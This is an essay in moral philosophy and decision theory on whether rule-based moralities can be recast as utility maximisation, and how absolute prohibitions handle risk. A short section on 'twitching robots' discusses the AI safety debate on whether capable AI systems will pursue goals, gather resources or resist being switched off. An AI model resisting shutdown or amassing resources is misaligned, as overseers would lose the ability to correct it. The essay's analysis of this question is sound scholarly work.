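The polite guest can accept that only consequences matter, as long as these include whether she took the largest slice. Philosophers have tried the same approach with morality as a whole. To "consequentialise" a theory that requires people to follow rules, they look for a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. If this always works, people who act on principle are also maximising something.

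### Abe's promise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* starts from act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome, which leaves open how to rank outcomes. Utilitarians rank them by total welfare and egoists by what is best for themselves, but someone could rank them by whether the agent has broken one of the Ten Commandments. That person would approve of the same acts as a believer who obeys the commandments because God willed them.

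The general recipe is to define an act's outcome as everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the act itself. We let whatever makes an act wrong under the original theory, such as breaking a promise, lower the rank of that act's outcome. We then rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of its forbidden alternatives.

The recipe is harder to apply to constraints, which are moral rules against doing a certain kind of act, even to prevent more acts of that kind. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking a promise of his own. Most people think he must not break it. In the table, every broken promise counts as −10 in the impartial ranking, while in Abe's own ranking his broken promise counts as −30 and anyone else's as −10.

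| Abe's choice | Promises broken | Impartial ranking | Abe's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep his promise | Bert's and Carl's | −20 | −20 |
| Break his promise | Abe's | −10 | −30 |

Under the impartial ranking, Abe should break his promise. Counting each broken promise as worse would not change this, because two would still be twice as bad as one. Abe's own ranking gives the right result because it gives his promise more weight than other people's. Bert's ranking would give the extra weight to Bert's promise, and a bystander could count all three equally. The encyclopedia's justification for the extra weight is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves that they don't have for what they let others do.

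With these numbers, Abe would still break his promise to stop four other people from breaking theirs, since keeping it would then score −40. To represent an absolute rule, we would need a weight that no number of other people's broken promises could match. Weights like that create further problems when outcomes are uncertain.

Abe may also think he should not break a promise today to avoid breaking two later. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, describes Jennie Louise's proposal to make the ranking depend on the time as well as the person. Suppose Abe gives −30 to breaking a promise on the present day and −10 to breaking one on any other day. Tomorrow he will be able to break one promise to avoid breaking two next week. Today he gives −10 to breaking the one and −20 to breaking the two, so he hopes he will break the one. Tomorrow breaking the one will count as −30, with the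 two still at −20, so he will keep that promise. Abe maximises a utility function each day, but the function changes from one day to the next, so he could pay today to arrange for the promise to be broken and pay again tomorrow to cancel the arrangement.

Philosophers also dispute what such a ranking means. If Abe keeps his promise, the outcome is worse overall and may be worse for Abe too, so it can only be better "relative to Abe". Hurley takes up the complaint that nobody has an intuitive grasp of this idea. Some defenders speak instead of what Abe has most reason to prefer. Parents may reasonably prefer their own child's safety to that of a stranger's child without thinking that this would make the world better. This answer suits decision theory because utilities there represent preferences.

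A few philosophers deny that constraints require a different ranking for each person. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology, the family of theories built on duties and constraints, give everyone the same aims. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that constraints are logically consistent with a single impartial notion of value. But any ranking that only adds up equally bad broken promises will give the wrong answer in Abe's case.

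### Theories that no ranking fits

James Dreier has defended the thesis that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar views have none. He takes consequentialism to be the claim that there is exactly one thing, the good, that everyone ought always to maximise. He represents the good by a complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds, and proves that a theory fits some such ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

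- *Agent neutrality.* If two people face a choice between the same worlds, the same worlds are right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas.* Every menu contains at least one right option.
- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one menu, y is wrong in every menu that contains x.

Abe's morality violates agent neutrality. Brown considers representing it by a single ranking of world-person pairs. But whether one world ranks higher for Abe than another does for Bert never affects what either should do. Many different rankings therefore fit the theory equally well, and there is no reason to call any one of them the good. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that we are all maximising one thing, but it does not show that Abe lacks a utility function, since decision theorists don't expect to compare one person's utilities with another's.

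Moral dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. Suppose Abe has promised each of three friends to be with them at noon, in three different places, and his theory forbids ever breaking a promise. Whatever he does is wrong, but if we rank finitely many options, at least one has nothing above it and so would count as right. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which each visit ranks below one of the others. This makes every visit wrong, as the theory requires, but no utility function can represent such a ranking. Dreier responds that a theory which leaves someone with no right option is not plausible. Brown also finds such dilemmas implausible, but he regards whether they are possible as a substantive question, and he counts it in favour of consequentialism that the theory takes a side.

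Brown uses a form of utilitarianism that accepts good enough results to show how a theory can violate dominance. On this view, an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as the best available option.

| Welfare of the three options | Least that is good enough | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first menu, the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong, so 100 must rank above 80. In the second menu, both are right, so they must rank equally. The rule against taking the largest slice of cake also violates dominance, since the medium slice is wrong when the only alternative is the small one but right when a larger slice is available.

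The permission to sacrifice oneself causes a similar problem. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you have one aspirin. Taking it yourself would relieve more pain, but surely you may give it away. The encyclopedia describes a theory that allows this by ranking acts twice, once by everyone's welfare and once by the welfare of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative does better on both rankings.

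Suppose you can choose between one unit of welfare for both of you, one for the stranger alone, and one for you alone. The last option is wrong because the first does better on both rankings. The second is right because the first does no better for the stranger. But without the first option, you may choose either of the other two because their totals are equal. So this theory also violates dominance. Like Nora with her two utility functions, you can follow it without a single ranking that determines your choice.

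We can restore dominance by treating "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when 120 was not" as different outcomes. Brown objects that too many rankings would then fit the theory, as they do when outcomes include the person. But that does not matter if all we want is some utility function that fits. Brown's theorem therefore limits consequentialising only if something restricts what outcomes may include.

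### Too much in the outcome, or too little

Any agent can be redescribed as a utility maximiser if we may write anything into an outcome. We can include in each outcome's description the choice that led to it, the options available and the time. We then assign a utility of 1 to the outcomes in which the agent does what she actually does, and 0 to all the others. The man who paid $3 to return to his original university post then maximised his utility, and so did someone who picked a post by rolling dice. The definition of rationality therefore excludes nobody, and advice to maximise utility gives no guidance, because whatever an agent does counts as following it.

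We could instead describe outcomes using only a few features, such as money, health and the number of broken promises. Abe then fails to maximise utility, but only because we have left out whose promise it is, which is what decides the matter for him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot justify leaving this out, since it applies to any finite set of outcomes, however we describe them. Anyone who calls Abe irrational on these grounds has assumed that a rational agent cannot care whose promise it is, which is the point in dispute.

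A defender of the definition needs a rule that allows what Abe cares about and excludes descriptions made up to fit the choices.

### Maurice at home

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, asks whether someone who follows Hume in taking ends as given can still require preferences to fit together. His example is Maurice, whom Levy used to defend cyclic preferences. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome, but mountaineering to home, because it would be cowardly to stay home when he could climb.

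If staying at home counts as a different outcome when he has turned down the mountains, a single ranking fits all three preferences.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down only Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

This seems right for Maurice, but the same method would defend anyone whose preferences look intransitive. We can describe every outcome by what the person turned down to get it, so that "Rome rather than mountaineering" differs from "Rome rather than home". Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity only restricts comparisons that share outcomes, so it no longer rules out any combination of choices he could make.

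It still restricts how he ranks the two ways of staying at home, but he can never choose between them, because staying at home means turning down whichever trip he is offered, Rome or the mountains. An observer could not learn from any of his choices whether he ranked them as the table does.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. If it is reasonable for Maurice to mind being a coward, staying at home counts as two different outcomes and his preferences are not circular. Otherwise it counts as one outcome, and they are circular. Suppose another traveller has the same preferences, but her only explanation is that the brochures for the trips were different colours. Under Broome's rule, she cannot split the outcomes, so she is irrational. Gustafsson's rule for when to merge outcomes works in the same way.

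The rule keeps transitivity from being trivial, but it gives up the idea that any end is rationally permissible. To apply it, we must already know which preferences are justified, and where none is, rationality requires indifference. A follower of Hume cannot accept this, because it means that someone can be irrational for caring about the colour of a brochure even if all her preferences are consistent. Broome's argument forces such a philosopher to accept either that transitivity restricts nothing people do or that rationality limits what they may want.

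A follower of Hume can reply that decision theory assumes a description of someone's options includes everything that matters to her, and need not ask whether those things ought to matter. We should distinguish the two outcomes if and only if Maurice really minds cowardice. The same goes for the traveller who really minds the colour of a brochure. On this view, a person is irrational only if her preferences conflict by her own account of what she cares about.

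This reply works only if we can find out what she cares about without relying on the choices we want to assess. If choosing the mountains over home were enough to prove that Maurice minds cowardice, any choice could be used to justify its own redescription. But we usually have other evidence, such as what people say, what they feel ashamed of and how they deliberate. If the man with the three university posts admits that a post is worth the same to him whatever he gave up for it, he contradicts himself, and we don't need Broome's rule to show this.

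Abe passes both tests. He minds breaking his own promise more than he minds Bert breaking his, and few people think that is unreasonable. But he satisfies Broome's rule only once we have decided that his concern is justified, which is a question about promises. Someone who thinks a broken promise is equally bad whoever breaks it could use the same rule to condemn him.

### Fairness and regret

Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, discusses the principle that an agent should select the acts with the best outcomes, which looks like a minimal requirement of instrumental rationality. He finds that it assumes both that considerations irrelevant to an agent's values should not determine her choices and that she should look only forward. He argues that the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets the treat, and abides by the result,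 violates one assumption or the other.

The usual defence of the mother counts the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome. Verbeek rejects this defence, along with Broome's way of handling such cases, because he thinks consequentialism does not allow outcomes to include fairness. He thinks the two assumptions are central to consequentialism and prevent an agent from taking fairness, guilt, disappointment or regret into account, so he rejects them as requirements of rationality. He therefore keeps the narrow notion of an outcome but gives up the claim that rational people must judge by outcomes alone.

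A forward-looking agent may still be able to care about fairness. A collector may want to own an original painting and have no interest in a perfect copy. The two differ only in their past, but she wants something she will have in the future. Similarly, the mother can want a future in which Abigail has a treat that she won in a fair toss. Regret is harder to fit in, because it partly depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

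### What would have happened otherwise

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) systematically include this kind of information in outcomes. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die whom the drug would have saved. To represent this preference, we need to know what would have happened to each patient with the other treatment. A counterfactual utility function therefore assigns a number to each combination of a decision, its result and the results that the alternatives would have had.

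Critics doubted that such preferences were coherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil gave the example of someone who must play Russian roulette with either a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of death. They described a counterfactual utility function that gives 1 for choosing the more dangerous game if only that game would have spared the player, and 0.5 for choosing the safer game if only the safer one would have. If the two games are independent, then

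EU(more dangerous game) = 1 × 5/6 × 1/7 ≈ 0.119

EU(safer game) = 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 ≈ 0.071

and the player should choose the game that is more likely to kill him. This is absurd, but Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who must release an arrestee or impose bail. About 17% of those released would be rearrested, against 14% of those given bail. A judge might still release people because she minds causing harm by coercion more than failing to prevent a crime. What looks crazy in roulette may be defensible in court, so the fault lies in the utilities that Gelman and Mikhaeil assigned to the game and not in counterfactual utilities as such.

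There was also a worry about transitivity. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three sums, with equal chances.

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 |
| C | $3, $5 or $7 |

Someone choosing between two lotteries may want only to win more than the other would have paid. If lotteries A, B and C each have three equally likely prizes averaging $5, and the draws are independent, A can beat B in five of the nine combinations, B beat C in five and C beat A in five. She then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences form a cycle if outcomes are only sums of money, but not if they include what the other lottery would have paid, because "A when B was the alternative" is then a different prospect from "A when C was the alternative". She ranks all the prospects with a 5/9 chance of winning equally, above all those with a 4/9 chance.

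Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over these fuller outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some counterfactual utility function represents them. The proof just applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a larger set of outcomes. By including regret in the utility function, Koch and colleagues can also account for a version of the Allais choices without violating independence.

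The theorem is more restrictive than assigning a utility of 1 to whatever a person does, because it fixes in advance what an outcome includes, and its axioms still exclude some preferences. For example, Gelman and Mikhaeil had proposed working out each option's chance of success first and then applying the utilities to those chances. Koch and colleagues show that such preferences can violate the independence axiom even with the fuller outcomes. The theorem also requires a great many comparisons. The doctor must rank policies that nobody could carry out, such as giving the drug to exactly the patients it would save, and must compare treating one population with treating another.

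Koch and colleagues recover ordinary utilities by adding a fifth axiom, under which what would have happened otherwise is irrelevant. Someone who makes the same decision in two situations must be indifferent between them if the actual results have the same probabilities. The doctor who minds doing harm accepts the other four axioms but rejects this one. Whether she is irrational therefore depends on whether rationality requires the fifth axiom, which the theorem does not settle.

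### Equal verdicts and equal reasons

Suppose Abe's ranking reproduces every verdict of his moral theory. Dreier concludes that the ranking and the theory are the same view in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from that of an outcome one should choose. If so, anyone who says what Abe should choose has already said which outcome is better.

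Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, answers that many theories distinguish goodness from what one should choose. He borrows a deliberately simple theory from Robert Nozick, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, but the ban on sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to say that happiness makes outcomes better while the ban limits how one may pursue it. Combining the two into one ranking loses this distinction, even if the verdicts stay the same.

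Schroeder also points out that supporters of consequentialising contradict one another. Douglas Portmore thinks a consequentialised theory is better than the one it replaces, because it combines sensible verdicts with the attractive idea that one may always bring about the best outcome. But if Dreier is right, the two are the same theory, so neither can be better than the other.

Hurley worries that the ranking may be an "explanatory fifth wheel". If we first decide that Abe must not break his promise, and rank the outcomes to match, the ranking cannot explain why he must not break it. W. D. Ross argued similarly in 1939 that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking them is wrong.

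Portmore and others reply that Abe's special responsibility for his own acts is a reason for his preference whatever we decide about promises, so they are not working backwards from the verdict. This reply is harder to make about killing. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard objects that a consequentialiser has to trace your refusal to a self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two explanations are compatible. You owe this person respect, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you do not kill her, and that is why killing her is wrong.

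This no longer suggests that you are being self-indulgent. But the explanation now begins with what you owe her, and someone who accepts that could conclude that killing her is wrong without mentioning a preference between outcomes. The preference seems to add nothing, unless one already believes that every reason for acting must come from a reason to want some outcome.

We can also redescribe consequentialist theories as deontological ones. Hurley shows how to "deontologize" a consequentialist theory by ranking acts instead of outcomes and treating a good result as one of the things that make an act better. The encyclopedia shows how to turn utilitarianism into a version of Kant's ethics by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. Nobody would take this as evidence that utilitarians have been following Kant, and our ability to describe Abe as a maximiser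 is no better evidence that he has been maximising.

If utilities only summarise preferences, Abe maximises utility, but we inferred his utilities from his principle, so we cannot use them to criticise it. If rational people must weigh costs and benefits and choose accordingly, Abe may not be maximising utility in that sense. He may keep his promise because he made it, without comparing the outcomes.

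### Twitching robots

AI safety researchers have had the same argument about machines. Yudkowsky had predicted that very capable systems would look like expected utility maximisers. In 2018, Rohin Shah objected that we can't predict how they will behave from this, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the universe. One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to the rest, the robot maximises expected utility. But nobody would say that it is pursuing a goal, or expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off.

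Richard Ngo developed the point in 2019 by distinguishing two things a system might have preferences about. If its preferences are about the state of the world at a particular time, the demand for coherence rules out some behaviour, but this account leaves out agents who care how a state comes about. If they are about whole histories, every possible course of behaviour is coherent. We had the same two options when describing Abe's outcomes.

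Katja Grace replied in 2021 that the prediction does not depend on which utility functions an observer could invent. If a system is already trying to bring something about, and conflicts among its preferences waste its resources, it has a reason to remove those conflicts. Its developers may too, and competition may favour systems without them. A system that reforms itself for these reasons will try to get more of what it already wants, and it has no reason to start twitching.

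Grace's reply is convincing for systems that already have goals of this kind. Like the follower of Hume who defends Maurice, she relies on what the agent actually cares about. But we cannot infer from her argument what a system will care about, or that it will care about results rather than principles. If a machine cared about keeping its own promises, the pressure to remove conflicts would tend to make it keep them more reliably.

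## How can an agent with absolute prohibitions choose under risk?

Abe gave breaking his own promise a fixed weight, so he would have broken it to stop four other people from breaking theirs. Some people, unlike Abe, think that certain rules hold whatever the consequences. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe as examples. Kant held that one must keep one's promises however bad the results, and Anscombe held that one must never knowingly punish a person for a crime he did not commit.

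Suppose Agnes will never kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. If she always knew what her acts would lead to, we could easily consequentialise her rule by ranking every outcome in which she kills an innocent person below every outcome in which she does not. But nearly everything she does carries some chance of killing someone. She could hit a pedestrian while driving a friend to the airport. Other absolute rules raise the same difficulty. For example, a person who must never break a promise may unknowingly break one she has forgotten.

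If Agnes must avoid every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person, she can do almost nothing. If her rule applies only when she is certain that she would kill, it will hardly ever apply. Huemer therefore considers a threshold t between these extremes. Agnes may risk breaking her rule for a good enough reason if the chance of breaking it is below t, but never if the chance is above t.

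Huemer argues that an agent still needs a threshold even if she forbids herself only to kill innocent people intentionally. The restriction seems to help because she can know that she doesn't intend to hit a pedestrian, even though she can't be sure that she won't. But she may have unconscious intentions, Huemer replies, and even if only conscious ones count, she still needs to know how likely it must be that her target is innocent for the prohibition to apply. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could say that he never meant to harm innocent people as such, since bombing a city full of soldiers would have suited him just as well. To condemn him, the rule must cover intentionally harming people whom one has good reason to believe innocent, and it must then specify how good that reason has to be.

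### Two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten innocent people unless someone shoots him. Agnes's rule allows her to kill a skier who is trying to kill others, but not one who doesn't know the danger he is causing.

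Suppose her threshold is 10%, and she thinks there is a 6% chance that each skier is innocent, whatever is true of the other. She may shoot either skier, since 6% is below 10%. But if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.1164

or 11.64%, which is too high. So she may take each shot but may not take both.

Agnes could reply that she should judge each shot separately, and that both are therefore permissible. But suppose she has one bullet and is such a good shot that she can kill both skiers with it. Firing it would be a single act with an 11.64% chance of breaking her rule, so she would have to let all twenty people die. It is hard to believe that whether she may save them depends on how many bullets she has.

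Huemer thinks the threshold conflicts with the plausible principle that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like that of a bomb disposal expert who can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but will set it off by cutting both. The skiers' case is different, because shooting one skier doesn't affect what happens when Agnes shoots the other.

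She could instead apply the threshold to her acts as a whole. After shooting one skier, she could shoot the other only if the chance of his innocence was below about 4.3%, because 1 − 0.94 × 0.957 is roughly 0.10. Whether she saves the second group would depend on whether she had already saved the first. Huemer shows that this approach becomes absurd when applied to a court system. Suppose the courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 10,000. After 1,054 convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person exceeds 10%, and they would have to stop convicting people. If each juror kept a separate total, the standard of proof would depend on the jurors' previous trials.

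People with overriding aims face the same difficulty as people with overriding prohibitions. Huemer imagines a donor who thinks a new artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of ordinary welfare. She has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to continue. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below her threshold, she should give each $10,000 to the poor instead when she considers the artists separately. But the chance that at least one will succeed is above her threshold, so she should support both.

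Another complaint about thresholds is that any particular figure is arbitrary. This alone might not worry Agnes much, since speed limits are arbitrary too and a small error in one usually matters little. But her threshold makes an enormous difference to what she may do. She may run a 9.9% risk of killing one innocent person to save a million people, but not a 10.1% risk to save a billion.

### Whose risk is it?

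Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by applying it to each potential victim separately. They think a rule against killing can rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 6% chance that Agnes will wrongly kill him, but the danger to the other skier does not strengthen his objection. She may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts can also stay open, even though they are bound to punish some innocent people, because each defendant faces only a small risk of undeserved punishment.

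This fits the case of the skiers well, and it explains why adding up risks to different people seemed wrong. But Huemer points out that the original problem returns when two acts endanger the same person. If each act carries an independent 6% chance of violating the same man's rights, Agnes may perform either but not both. Huemer admits that such cases are rarer.

Another of Huemer's examples is more damaging. Joe, whose threshold is 10%, is a soldier in a just war. He can end it with any of three tactics, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take.

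| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent deaths to expect on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Killing the brother is absolutely forbidden because the risk to him is slightly above the threshold. Destroying a city is certain to kill a million civilians, but no civilian faces a risk above 10%, so a good enough result can justify destroying it. If Joe had to choose between the two, he would have to destroy the city. Aboodi and colleagues could avoid this by also limiting the total number of people Joe may expect to wrong, but a limit on totals caused the trouble with the skiers.

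### Putting violations first

Another approach is to drop the threshold and build the rule into Agnes's utilities. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why giving killing an innocent person a utility of minus infinity, the obvious way to do this, fails. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three medicines that would cure him, with a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of causing a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three medicines have the same expected utility, and maximising it does not favour the safest.

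Lexicographic utilities avoid this by giving each outcome a pair of numbers. We compare the first numbers, and consider the second only if the first are equal, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if they begin with the same one. For Agnes, the first number is −1 if she kills an innocent person and 0 if she does not, and the second measures everything else. A killing is (−1, 0), a mild headache is (0, −1) and a thousand headaches are (0, −1,000), so no number of headaches is as bad as a killing. To find an act's expected utility, we average each number separately. If the doctor shares Agnes's utilities, the three medicines have expected utilities of

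(−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0)

and the doctor chooses the safest.

Agnes satisfies every axiom except continuity, like Hammond's agent who minimises the chance of death and counts candy bars only to break ties. Continuity requires some gamble between a killing and (0, 0), the outcome with neither a killing nor a headache, to be exactly as good as a headache for sure, (0, −1). A gamble with a chance q of a killing has an expected utility of (−q, 0). This is worse than (0, −1) if q is more than zero and better if q is zero, so no value of q makes them equal.

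Hammond also derived a form of lexicographic expected utility, but it does not allow for Agnes's preferences. He wanted his theory to cover moves in a game that nobody is expected to make, which usually have zero probability, so he gave them infinitesimal probabilities. These are greater than zero but so small that no finite number of them adds up to 1. His agent compares options by their ordinary expected utility and uses infinitesimal chances only to break ties. If a killing has a utility of −1,000 and a headache −1, an infinitesimal chance ε of killing has an expected utility of −1,000ε, which is better than −1. This agent would therefore accept the chance of killing to avoid a headache, but Agnes would refuse. Hammond also keeps continuity for ordinary probabilities, including one in 100 million, so his theory still rules out Agnes's preferences.

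Breaking continuity commits her to paying any price for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose she has to deliver a medicine that will save 1,000 people if it arrives today. On the fast road, she has a two in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian. On the slow road, the chance is one in 100 million, but she will arrive too late. If we add 1 to the second number for each life saved, the expected utilities are

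fast road: (−0.00000002, 1,000)

slow road: (−0.00000001, 0)

and she takes the slow road. She would do the same if the medicine could save a billion people. Because two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of killing someone, the second number would hardly ever affect what she did.

She faces no guaranteed loss, and neither does the woman who would pay for any reduction in the risk to her vote. But hardly anyone who believes in an absolute rule against killing lives like this. Agnes meant to rule out killing as a way of saving people, not to give up every other concern.

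### Ignoring the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, keeps the lexicographic order but proposes that Agnes ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The threshold may depend on the moral stakes and on how much time and other resources she has for the decision. If she ignores chances below one in 20 million, she ignores the risk to pedestrians on both roads. That leaves (0, 1,000) for the fast road and (0, 0) for the slow one, so she takes the fast road and delivers the medicine in time.

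This solves the problem only for risks below the cut-off. If the chance of killing a pedestrian were 1.1% on the fast road and 1% on the slow one, both risks would count, and Agnes would again let any number of people die to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Martin Smith illustrates this with a pile of painkillers. Suppose ten of the 100 million pills are poisoned, and Agnes picks one at random for a friend with a headache. If we count the friend's death as one outcome, its probability is one in ten million, which is above the cut-off, so she must not hand over a pill. If we count death from each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 100 million, so she may ignore all ten. Even if 50 million pills were poisoned, she could ignore each possible death in the same way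 and give her friend a pill with an even chance of killing him.

Martin Smith's own solution is to ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough, rather than if it is improbable enough. Grouping ten equally abnormal deaths does not make any of them more normal, so it no longer matters how we list them. But Agnes would then have to judge how abnormal a death would be, which may be harder than estimating its probability.

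Small risks also add up across people. If 100 million drivers each make one trip with a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar asks whether people who weaken an absolute principle to allow for such risks must abandon it in the long run. The principle is that we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. On Lazar's account, nobody can claim relief from a headache if a stranger would die as a result, because anyone would have a duty to put up with the headache to save the stranger. People have no duty to give up their legs to save a stranger, so if enough people would otherwise lose their legs, their claims can together outweigh a life.

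Agnes can say that the other drivers' trips are not her acts. This is a fair answer for someone whose rule covers only her own acts, but a government deciding whether to allow driving cannot give it.

### A ceiling on the good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lazar and Lee-Stronach's 2019 proposal for representing Agnes with ordinary utilities. Each further life she saves adds less utility, and the total never reaches 100, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. If she kills one person to save others, the total is always below −900, so she may never do it, however many she would save. But she may run some risk of killing someone to save others.

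To see how much, suppose that saving n lives has a utility of 100n/(n + 100). If she saves them whether or not she kills someone, an act with a probability q of killing one innocent person has an expected utility of

100n/(n + 100) − 1,000q

and she may perform it, instead of doing nothing, if this is at least zero.

| Lives saved | Utility of saving them | Highest permissible risk of killing |
|---|---|---|
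| 1 | 0.99 | 0.099% |
| 100 | 50 | 5% |
| 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 9.999% |

The risk Agnes may take rises with the number of lives saved but never reaches 10%. A graver violation could have a utility of −10,000, and then she could never take a 1% risk of committing it. This clearly improves on a fixed threshold, because her response to a risk just below 10% now depends on how much good the act would do. She also obeys continuity, so the usual theorem applies to her.

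The ceiling causes trouble when Agnes can already save a great many people. Saving 10,000 for certain has a utility of about 99.01. A 99% chance of saving a billion people, with a 1% chance of saving nobody, has an expected utility just under 99, so she prefers to save the 10,000. If a billion people are in danger and she would choose the 10,000 by lottery, her preference gives each person a one in 100,000 chance of survival instead of a 99% chance. She therefore breaks Harsanyi's principle that one should choose an option that is better for each person.

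If the utility of deaths has a similar limit, at −100, she becomes reckless about disasters. Suppose she must choose between losing 10,000 lives for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of losing a billion lives and a 1% chance of losing none. She prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is just above −99 and the utility of the certain loss is −99.01.

These results arise only at larger numbers if the utility of saving lives approaches its ceiling more slowly. If saving n lives had a utility of 100n/(n + 1,000,000), Agnes would save the billion people. But saving 1,000 people would then have a utility of only about 0.1, and she could run no more than a 0.01% risk of killing one person to save them, which seems too cautious.

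The skiers also present a new problem. Suppose each avalanche threatens 400 people, and we use the original formula again. Shooting one skier has an expected utility of 80 − 60 = 20, so Agnes should do it. Shooting both saves 800 people, which has a utility of 88.9, but the two 6% risks subtract 120, leaving −31.1. She should shoot only one. The answer no longer depends on how many bullets she has, but it means letting 400 people die because she has already saved 400 others.

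Huemer recommends the simpler method of giving each violation a finite weight and multiplying it by its probability. If one killing is as bad as 1,000 deaths that Agnes fails to prevent, a 6% chance of killing counts as 60 deaths. She should then shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because she saves 400 people each time. Her rule would still forbid killing one person to save 900, but it would no longer be absolute, because she would have to kill one innocent person to save 1,001. Huemer doubts that there is any evidence for absolute rules over moderate ones like this.

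### Does decision theory favour consequentialists?

Jackson and Smith concluded that uncertainty is a serious problem for absolute moral theories. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) are more optimistic. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, they argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist moral theories, though some variations less easily, and that it may not be ethically neutral. They also ask whether a model that gives the right verdicts may still leave out people's reasons for holding these theories, or misrepresent how those people think.

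Bounded utilities may misrepresent Agnes's reason for refusing to kill one person to save a million. They make the millionth life saved worth far less than the first, but she may think that every life matters equally and that she has no right to save any of them by killing. The model derives her refusal from a claim about the value of saving lives, which is also why it gives the wrong verdict when large numbers of lives are at stake.

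In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar looks for a decision theory suited to deontology and finds that the usual arguments for expected utility fit deontology badly. Agnes denies that a good enough result justifies killing now, so the argument that maximisers do better in the long run is unlikely to persuade her. Lazar finds the appeal to representation theorems hardly more promising. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne offer another argument, which assumes that adding 0.01 to an outcome's probability should matter equally whether the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. Someone with a probability threshold would reject this, because a rise that takes her past the threshold matters far more to her than any other.

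Lazar nevertheless thinks that deontologists can use an approach based on expected utility if they change it in important ways. One change concerns moral options, which are permissions to do less than the best. Suppose you have the last ticket for a play that would give you 10 units of enjoyment and a stranger 12. A simple maximiser must give the ticket away, but most people think you may either keep it or give it up. Your own enjoyment justifies keeping the ticket without requiring you to keep it, and a single number for each option cannot express the distinction between justifying and requiring. Lazar criticises Colyvan and colleagues for leaving this distinction out.

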